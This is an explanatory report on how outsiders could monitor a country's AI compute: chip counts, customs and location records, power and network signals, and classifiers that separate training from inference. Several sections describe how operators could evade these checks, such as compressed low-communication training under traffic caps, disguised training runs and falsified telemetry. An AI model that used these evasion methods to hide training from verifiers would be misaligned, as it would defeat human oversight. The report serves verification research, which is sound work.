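# What compute monitoring can reveal about a country's AI development, and what finer detail costs

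## What a country's computing can tell an outsider

Compute monitoring means observing AI hardware to learn what its owner does with it. "Compute" is computing work, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours. A chip-hour is one AI chip occupied for one hour. An AI chip, such as an Nvidia data-centre GPU or a Google TPU, is a processor for the large matrix calculations that make up modern AI. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another.

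A government could try to follow another country's AI development through its researchers, algorithms or data, but compute has attracted more attention because it is physical. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, makes the case for focusing on compute. Leading AI systems need huge amounts of it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The hardware fills large buildings, and inspectors can count it. Its owner can also withhold it from others, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Few firms have much of it, and a single company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

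The board also points out that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. The compute inside a country's borders is therefore not the same as the compute its developers can use, and an outsider who measures one may badly misjudge the other.

### The trace that training leaves

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computing that changes those numbers. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's replies.

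Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model to get its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back from the errors in those predictions to calculate how a small change in each parameter would increase or decrease the errors. The results are called gradients. In the optimizer update, the chips use the gradients to change the parameters, and the next step starts with the updated model. Inference needs only the forward pass.

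A large run spreads this work over thousands of chips, which must pool their gradients before the update. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes the pattern this produces at an electricity meter. Power is high during the forward and backward passes and dips while the chips exchange gradients, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so power rises and falls across the whole cluster together. Inference has no such shared cycle, because the software that serves users adds and drops requests at every step, which evens out the load.

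Their power traces come from a simulation, but measurements in real facilities are consistent with them. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) summarises a study of how many extra servers cloud data centre operators could safely add to an existing power supply. The spare capacity was about 3 per cent for training, because the servers' power use peaks at the same time, and about 21 per cent for inference.

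A regular pattern in the power supply is evidence that somebody is training a model, but it reveals little about the kind of training. The same three phases occur in every kind, so a developer who adjusts a finished model on a modest set of documents (fine-tuning) goes through the same cycle as one who builds a new model from nothing. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the two even overlap in speed, with 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second for full training and 0.3 to 0.7 for fine-tuning. The job is also hard to identify from a chip's instructions, because the chip receives only a long sequence of extremely low-level ones (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

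### Operator, verifier and declaration

Most monitoring proposals involve an operator, the company or state body that runs the chips, and a verifier, the outside party that checks what the chips are doing. The operator makes a declaration stating which workloads ran, where and when. A workload is one particular job, such as a training run or a chatbot service.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) illustrates these roles with an experiment on a single chip. The operator controls all the software and may try to hide training. The verifier owns a current probe on the chip's power cable, and the operator cannot touch the probe. The operator's declaration says that the chip does only inference or sits idle, and the verifier has to find out, without trusting it, whether the chip did anything else. Kimpson counts a five-second stretch of the recording as training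 if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, a definition specific enough to score a test against.

All of this assumes that the verifier has been given access. Without an agreement, an outsider has to rely on evidence available from outside, such as buildings, power lines, chip sales and published spending. An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks treats what is visible from outside as a first step towards access, because once a state has identified a data centre, an agreement could require the operator to produce logs of its use.

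### Six questions, from coarse to fine

An outsider's questions about a country's AI might range from simple totals to intentions. The answers in the table are invented to show the kind of answer each question needs.

| Question | What an answer might look like | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute exists? | 200,000 AI chips at eleven sites | Whether the chips are running |
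| How much of it is in use? | 70 per cent of all chip-hours in October | What the chips are computing |
| What share goes to training? | Half of the chip-hours in use | Whether that is one large run or hundreds of small ones |
| How large is the largest run? | 30 million chip-hours over three months | Which model came out of it |
| Which model, and which data? | This program, these parameters, this collection of texts | What the developer wants the model for |
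| What is the research for? | Automating the developer's own AI research | Whether the plan will change |

A verifier can often work out an upper limit on a quantity without observing it directly. A site with 10,000 chips can supply at most 21.6 million chip-hours in ninety days. If half of them went to training, no run confined to that site used more than 10.8 million chip-hours. The largest run could be a hundredth of that size if the company divided the time equally among a hundred experiments. A run could also exceed the limit if it used chips at other sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers may be able to link clusters of, say, 5,000 chips each into one large run, and they expect anyone breaking an agreement to try this.

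It is hard for an outsider to tell how a country's AI computing is split between training and inference. Most chips that run AI can also train it, according to the *Summary* of that report (both from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), so the type of chip usually doesn't show which it is being used for. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open research question whether patterns in processor utilisation could reliably distinguish training, inference and work unrelated to AI.

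The purpose of computing is even harder to determine from outside. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how a developer divides its compute among pre-training (the long first stage of building a model), later training stages, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. If internal inference grew much faster than service to customers, that could suggest that AI systems were taking over more of the company's own research. Developers probably have the raw numbers already, since they track compute closely to control costs. According to the paper, the main difficulty would probably be sorting the uses into categories. An outsider who can only meter the computing would find this much harder, because a model does much the same arithmetic whether it is answering a customer or writing code for its successor. To tell the two apart, the outsider would need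 to know who sent the request and why.

### Granularity in place, time and content

Granularity is the level of detail a monitoring method provides about place, time and content. The method may cover a whole country, a single site or a single chip. It may give one figure a year, one an hour or many a second. It may show only the amount of computing, or also the type (training or inference), the exact workload and, at the finest level, the purpose.

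A monitoring method can give fine detail on some things and little on others. Kimpson's probe is very fine in place and time, reading one chip almost 200,000 times a second, but the verifier can use it only to judge whether the current looks like the declared work, not to identify the model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board discusses a nearly opposite system, in which developers notify a government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and compute providers check the notification. Such a register would be slow and would not show what individual chips do from hour to hour, but it would record who is training and where.

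A call for "more detailed monitoring" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of detail is needed. To verify a cap on the size of training runs, a verifier must know how much computing is being done and of what type, at enough sites and often enough that no run can be missed. Verifying a ban on a particular use of AI requires knowing what the computing is for, and very fast readings of electric current reveal little about that.

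The information negotiators can get also limits what they can agree on. As War on the Rocks notes, the 1963 nuclear test-ban treaty left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive verification. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that the AI rules China, the United States and others consider will likewise depend largely on whether anyone can check them. Operators also have reasons to resist sharing fine detail. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even basic facts such as a site's location or total capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

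### Three families of methods and the access they need

A verifier takes aggregate measurements by counting the chips and reading their power draw, network traffic or utilisation. This requires access to the building, its cables or the chips' own counters, but not to the operator's code.

Re-running checks declared work by repeating a sample of it on other hardware and comparing the result with the declared one. The operator has to hand over the code and data for that sample, normally to a mutually trusted facility (a data centre that both sides believe will run the checks correctly and leak nothing).

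Analysis of code and records means reading the operator's programs, logs and job lists directly. This requires either inspectors with permission to do so or a tamper-proof device that reads them and reports only its conclusion.

The families work best in combination. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of it as possible by any available method, and the operator then argues that too few unconfirmed chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose the verifier has confirmed 20 million of the 21.6 million chip-hours at the site above. The operator would then have to argue that a forbidden run could not fit into the remaining 1.6 million, even combined with unconfirmed chip-hours at other sites. Access to code can also make a meter more useful. If the operator briefly lets the verifier see which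 code is running, the verifier can record the readings that permitted work produces and later watch for departures from them.

Scher and Thiergart also point out that physical access can often replace technology in obtaining finer detail. A government that admits inspectors to its data centres can do without some of the secure hardware it would otherwise have to wait for, since nobody has finished building it yet.

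### Who is asking, and what exists now

Regulators want this information to check whether companies at home follow the rules, treaty partners want it to check whether the other side is complying, and rivals want it to judge how far ahead or behind they are. Demand grew in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies, by the think tank IFP's count, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favour a deal akin to nuclear arms control, with verification on both sides. In November, the head of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a general pause but outlines legislation with risk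 assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails, including that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

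No international regime for monitoring compute is in operation as of early December 2026. In September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither provides for inspecting data centres. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated 24 November and written by twelve Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), examines how the two countries could turn governance goals into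 concrete claims that each can check. The researchers discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches, and concede that the mechanisms differ in maturity and still need research, testing and talks with public authorities and industry.

Existing monitoring relies heavily on what operators choose or have to report. The EU, the United States and China had all introduced some kind of audit and self-reporting requirements by the time of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief, which adds that self-reporting does not replace outside verification. Data-centre operators know how much compute each customer uses, and Sastry and colleagues note that this alone can rule out some high-compute projects. Outsiders can estimate a company's compute from its spending, but this reveals little about how the company uses it. Most of the more ambitious mechanisms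 still needed years of research and development when Scher and Thiergart surveyed them in 2024. However, MIRI argues that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately if the governments concerned consented, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty.

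## Counting chips, power and network capacity

Once inspectors have counted a country's chips, they can calculate how much computing those chips could do in a given time. The result is a ceiling on what the country could run, whatever it actually runs. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Utilisation in this formula is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves in practice. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another.

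A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP every second at 40 per cent utilisation. That peak is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), a training run on this cluster could use at most about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day and 10²⁶ after about 29 days.

Policymakers have used both levels as rough proxies for how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and developers of models with such capabilities have extra duties. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*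 (2025) reports that about 30 public models were above the EU threshold in April 2025 and 2 were above the US one. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps databases of AI models and hardware, identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. It extrapolates that there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Both thresholds apply to a single model, but the formula describes hardware. The cluster in the example could instead use its ninety days to train thirty models of 10²⁵ FLOP each.

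Errors in the inputs multiply. The peak rate depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the rate is about half that with 16-bit numbers. A verifier who does not know which format the developer uses is uncertain by a factor of two even before counting chips. Suppose the verifier also knows only that the cluster has between 80,000 and 120,000 chips and runs at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation. The ninety-day ceiling then lies between about 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out a violation of a cap, the verifier has to use the highest plausible value of every input, so many clusters that comply with the cap will appear capable of exceeding it.

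### Production, customs and location records

AI chips are easiest to count at the source, because few companies design or make them. Epoch AI tracks sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. It warns that delivered chips may take more time to come online. Sales data also show only the first buyer, which may be a front company. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

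Customs records can show where chips went next, but they have large gaps. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), a study of chips of all kinds, found that domestic production and reported imports together account for only half of American chip consumption. Chips often enter a country inside finished goods, which customs officers record under other headings. Differences between two countries' records can suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but the two customs services may also have classified or valued the same shipments differently.

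A registry of individual chips, with their owners and locations, would close some of these gaps. Owners would update it after every sale or move, and inspectors would check it by visiting sites. Such checks can reveal discrepancies. According to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. Investigators could start from the difference of about 50,000 chips, though it does not show where those chips are.

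Between visits, the chips themselves could provide evidence of where they are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the leading method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to a chip, the chip replies with an authenticated identity, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that close to a server in Kuala Lumpur cannot be in mainland China. Satellite navigation would be less useful because its signals are too weak to penetrate data centres and are easy to fake.

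A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. A chip that never replies may be broken, unplugged or in the wrong country. Someone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity could also answer from a different machine. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", recommends following up leads with physical inspections, and argues that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales.

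All these methods miss rented compute. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates, for instance, leave out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent through the cloud, which American rules generally permit.

### Satellite images and electricity data

An outsider without access to records can still find large data centres in satellite images. The images show a site's cooling equipment and electrical substation, often during construction, and from these an analyst can estimate the most power the site could draw. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives a rough chip count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts and was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the 100,000-chip cluster would need about 110 megawatts.

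Newer generations of chips do more computing per watt, so an analyst who guesses the wrong generation will misjudge how much computing a site can do. A building full of ordinary web servers can also look much like one full of AI chips. Satellites are best at finding giant sites, so a government that wanted to hide its chips could spread them over many small ones.

Electricity statistics could help to cover the smaller sites, but even the United States has no complete ones. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, started three voluntary pilot studies of electricity use, cooling and servers, covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around the capital (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual national survey, Form EIA-872, of every data centre designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. Voltgrid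 News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, will accept comments until 26 January 2027 and plans to run the survey that year. The notice does not list the questions or specify whether companies must answer, but in a reply published in April by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), the agency said it planned a mandatory survey.

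A one-megawatt threshold corresponds to roughly 900 H100s, far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, so the survey could reach nearly every site of interest. But EIA would publish only aggregate figures, and an annual national figure is far too coarse to show a training run. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. Ninety days of training on the example cluster would use about 0.24 terawatt-hours, less than one seven-hundredth of that. The survey would therefore be much more useful to an American regulator who could see each site's answers than to a foreign government reading the published tables.

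IFP wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's cooperation, though the results might never become public.

### Estimates for the United States and China

Published estimates agree that the United States has most of the world's AI compute and China is a distant second, but their figures for the gap differ, partly because they count different things.

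| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chips by the country where they ended up, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Known large clusters by location, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Chips by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |

The estimate of where chips ended up comes from Epoch AI's customs data and includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI derived the May 2025 shares from a database of individual clusters that, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), captures only 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity. The shares may therefore reflect which owners publicise their machines as much as who has them. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same source, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and omit China from their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The ownership shares come from Epoch AI's *Introducing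 the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and the five American companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies also own chips abroad, so their share does not show how much capacity is in the United States.

To estimate absolute totals, analysts convert all chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. Epoch AI describes the conversion as approximate because chips also differ in memory and software. It considers the conversion more accurate for training than for other uses. By this measure, the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s at the end of 2025.

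The largest uncertainty about China is smuggling, which Epoch AI estimated in two ways. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, and scales that figure up to account for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the volume each one sells. The medians were about 530,000 and 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods use different evidence and give fairly close results, but the range is wide because the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent.

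The same report implies that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding the smuggled chips gives a total of about 1.9 million, though the uncertainty in the smuggling estimate alone means it could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8 million. If all 1.9 million could work on a single job at 40 per cent utilisation, they would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a day and a half. In practice they could not, because they are in many places and belong to many owners. Still, any country with a large stock of chips could cross a threshold of that size, so a national total reveals little about whether it has.

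The size of individual sites is more informative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. OpenAI has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate for the whole of China. In 2025 it used about half of them for research and training and about half to serve users, but Epoch AI took that split from reported figures, not from the number of chips.

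These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. In three months, one company's chip line added about as much computing power as China had in total at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which separately estimates China's total, expresses hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible estimate.

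### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

A verifier who knows how the chips are connected can lower the ceiling a great deal. In a large training run, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model and must exchange gradients with the other groups at every step, while groups that serve users have no gradients to exchange. If the links between groups are too slow to carry gradients, the formula counts only the chips in one group, however many groups the site contains.

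Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate the network traffic needed to train and run DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step, or more than 100 gigabytes a second if steps take around ten seconds. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions needs about 1.4 megabytes a second, because text is very compact. An interconnect limit caps traffic at a rate between the two.

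Suppose the cap is 10 megabytes a second and the groups are training a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, an update is a trillion bytes and takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to send. Ordinary training sends an update at every step, so the run would be about 10,000 times slower than normal. Each group could still train alone, but 72 chips of the speed assumed earlier would need about eleven years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

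Training methods that communicate little weaken this considerably. In DiLoCo, the best known, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps before the groups average their changes. A developer can also compress the changes before sending them. The table shows the effect under the same 10-megabyte cap, assuming each step takes ten seconds and computing pauses during each exchange.

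| Method | Computing between exchanges | Time to send one update | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 10 seconds | 28 hours | About 10,000 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps | 83 minutes | 28 hours | About 21 times |
| Exchange every 500 steps, compressed a hundredfold | 83 minutes | 17 minutes | About 1.2 times |

When both techniques are used together, the cap hardly slows the computing. But training may progress less with each step when the groups' copies drift apart for so long, and compression discards information, so training would slow by more than the last row suggests. It is uncertain how much more it would slow for the largest models. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would raise the slowdown in the last row to about 3 times. Wiping the chips' memory at intervals would also limit how much training a group could accumulate between wipes.

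Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on network traffic using real hardware, but only two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. Switching to DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their alarm, set at 1 megabyte a second, still detected the training because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. A more careful evader would spread each exchange over a longer time. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their attempt naive and say they do not know whether a dangerous training run could work with much less traffic.

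The paper lists other weaknesses. Its monitor is software on the operator's own machines, so the operator could falsify the readings. A serious version would need hardware that the operator cannot alter and a check that no other cable connects the groups. Some kinds of training also send little data between groups. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, consists largely of inference, and some fine-tuning methods change only a small fraction of the parameters. It is unclear whether an interconnect limit would stop these kinds of training.

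How much a cap on network capacity restricts permitted uses depends on what they send. At two bytes for each token (a word or piece of a word), 10 megabytes a second carries 5 million tokens a second, which is ample for text. Pictures and video are much bulkier. In the test, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second, close to the 1-megabyte limit. Video needed less because the chips took so long to compute each clip, but that may change as chips and models get faster. An ordinary high-definition stream takes about 5 megabits a second, so a group under the 10-megabyte cap could deliver only about 16 at once. Systems that take in video, such as robots or agents that watch a screen, would need a high limit on incoming data, which an operator could misuse to send in updated parameters.

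The limit also slows the loading of models. A finished model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take 28 hours to reach a group, the same as a training update. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts above the limit, or sending the model through a server that the verifier trusts, which would first confirm that the model is approved. Otherwise, the limit reveals little about the operator's business, because the verifier sees how much data passes but not what it contains.

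### Chips that nobody has counted

A limit on traffic applies only to chips that the verifier knows about. The most explicit published figure for chips that would stay hidden comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly under mutual inspection. *AI 2040* describes itself as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the writing, reports the project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. At the optimistic end of the forecasters' range, about 0.1 per cent would be hidden.

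The estimate is based on locating data centres and tracing chips through their suppliers. Most chips are in giant data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. New chips would be even easier to track, because auditors stationed in the few factories that make them would make sure every chip went to an inspected site.

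The scenario's figure assumes that both governments open the records and enforce the rules at home. Without that cooperation, it looks optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips alone make up about 3 per cent of the world's total, twice the share that the scenario leaves hidden. Cooperation would make a real difference because selling these chips is legal inside China and the dealers advertise openly, so the Chinese government could easily find the sellers, whether it wanted to account for the chips or keep some hidden. Investigators also need to know how many chips exist to calculate what share they have found, and estimates of China's total differ by almost a factor of two.

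How much a hidden 1.5 per cent of chips matters depends on the rule. For China's estimated stock at the end of 2025, it would be about 28,000 H100-equivalents. According to the scenario's calculations, a hidden project of that relative size would be far smaller than the legal ones and would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. The same share is a much greater concern under a fixed cap on training runs, because those 28,000 chips, brought together in one place and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months.

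## Telling training from inference by power and activity

Counting chips gives only upper limits, so a verifier who wants tighter estimates has to find out what the chips are doing. According to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, there was no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or running an unrelated job such as a climate model. Three experiments from 2026 suggest that a verifier can usually tell from the chip's electrical behaviour, at least on one chip or one machine running work that the researchers chose.

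### Signals that show no code

Chip-level measures show how hard a chip is working and how much data it moves, without revealing the program or the data. Four of them could help separate training from inference.

| Signal | What tends to differ | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Power or current | Training repeats a cycle of busy and quiet phases | Other programs can also run in regular cycles |
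| Utilisation (how busy the chip's arithmetic units are) | Training keeps them busy, while inference is busy when reading a prompt and much less so when writing the answer | An operator can run training less efficiently |
| Memory | Training rewrites the parameters at every step, while inference leaves them alone | Ordinary counters show how much memory is in use, not what changes in it |
| Network traffic | Training sends gradients between groups of chips | Both kinds of work move a lot of data within a server |

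Scher and Thiergart thought that methods based on most of these signals could be ready within about a year, but that a determined state could fake the signals. Such a state might accept a 20 per cent higher training cost to make training look like inference.

A reading from a single moment is weak evidence. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) calculated how many arithmetic operations the chip performed for each byte it fetched from memory in 286 set-ups that involved no training. In 101 of them, the figure fell within the range for training. Changes in readings over time are much more informative.

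The optimizer update is the most distinctive part of training, since inference has no such step. During the forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices and uses each number many times after fetching it, so the arithmetic units stay busy and the current is high. During the update, the chip performs only a few operations on each parameter before it needs the next one, so the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and the current drops.

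Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, express the drop as a number:

depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the current ÷ median current)

The dip in current is close to zero during forward and backward passes, which draw a fairly even current. In recordings where a small update was hidden in a long stretch of inference, the dip was typically about 0.68, meaning that the current briefly fell by about two-thirds. A chip that pauses for lack of work also produces a dip, but with more high-frequency noise.

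### Counters on the chip

Nvidia chips have built-in counters that software can read once a second without slowing the work down. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these counters, which measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data passing to and from the rest of the machine. A more detailed Nvidia tool can make a job take at least thirteen times as long, which rules it out for continuous monitoring.

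Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 recordings on nine types of chip, from one in a laptop to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. The chips trained models, ran them, mined cryptocurrency, rendered images or sat idle. The recordings were used to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. This classifier was a random forest, which picks the most common answer from several hundred decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings. On recordings it had not seen, it correctly labelled 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows as training or not. It wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the windows without training as training.

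A classifier trained on eight types of chip was right at least 99 per cent of the time on the ninth. But one trained only on a laptop or desktop chip was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips, so a verifier needs recordings from a wide range of hardware.

To see how well an operator could hide training, the researchers invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. The disguises included making the chip look less busy and mixing training with other work. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. When the researchers left one family out of its examples, it caught 92 per cent of that family's cases on average, but only 43 per cent for the hardest family, which they had designed using knowledge of how the classifier worked. Disguised training was easier to catch when it ran on several chips at once,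 at 99.6 per cent or more, partly because the chips have to exchange data. But the largest machine had only eight chips, so this result may not hold for clusters of thousands.

Training on a given text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari argue that physical constraints like this favour the verifier in the long run. But a power reading does not show how much text the chip has processed, so energy alone cannot distinguish a chip that trained on one batch of text from a chip that ran the model on three batches of the same size.

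The results also assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a customer rents chips from a cloud company, because the company controls the software that produces the readings and the customer cannot alter it. But an operator that owns its chips can send the verifier invented readings, or old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not prevent this. Rahman and Tajdari therefore require tamper-resistant hardware that reads and signs the counters.

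### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a sensor that the verifier can own. They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 10 million readings a second. The chip ran inference and three kinds of training for each of 17 open-weight language models (models that anyone can download) with 4 to 21 billion parameters. They added 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip, and made ten five-second recordings of each workload, 930 in total.

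Their classifier first determines whether a recording shows AI work and, if so, whether it is training. It was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55 per cent for always guessing "training". Accuracy was still about 95 per cent when they kept only one reading in 256, so a real installation could use slower and probably cheaper sensors.

The test conditions were simpler than those in a working data centre. Each recording contained a single workload, and every training recording included at least one complete optimizer update. In the inference recordings, the models processed text without generating any, whereas a chatbot does both.

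Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested the classifier on each disguise after giving it examples of only the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the remaining one, which hides very small updates among long stretches of inference, between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in current raised this to at least 98 per cent, but caused some false alarms on recordings that had not been used to tune the rule. The disguises also slowed training, by 28 to 69 per cent in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the effect.

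An external probe gives the verifier one signal instead of nine, and someone has to install it on the machine and guard it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need to be on site continuously. But to deceive the probe, the operator has to change the work itself, which is harder than changing a report.

Measuring power both at the wall and on the chip makes deception even harder. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop machine to a household smart plug and compared the plug's reading with the chip's own. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the machine drew about 70 to 80 watts. Some disguises made the machine's main processor work so hard that this rose to between 180 and 230 watts, but the chip's counters did not register the increase.

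### The signature check

How well a classifier detects training depends on how closely its examples resemble what the operator does. Kimpson tested this by applying two classifiers built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings to new recordings from another H200 experiment. The classifier built only from examples of undisguised work completely missed the best-hidden training run. The other, whose examples also included disguised training, caught that run but labelled every window of ordinary prompt reading as training. A verifier would not have known in advance which error to expect.

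The signature check proposed by Scher and Thiergart does not need examples of training. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector reviews the code and records the chips' power or network activity. The inspector later compares the chips' activity with these recordings, called the reference, and reviews the code again only if the activity changes greatly or the operator introduces a new workload.

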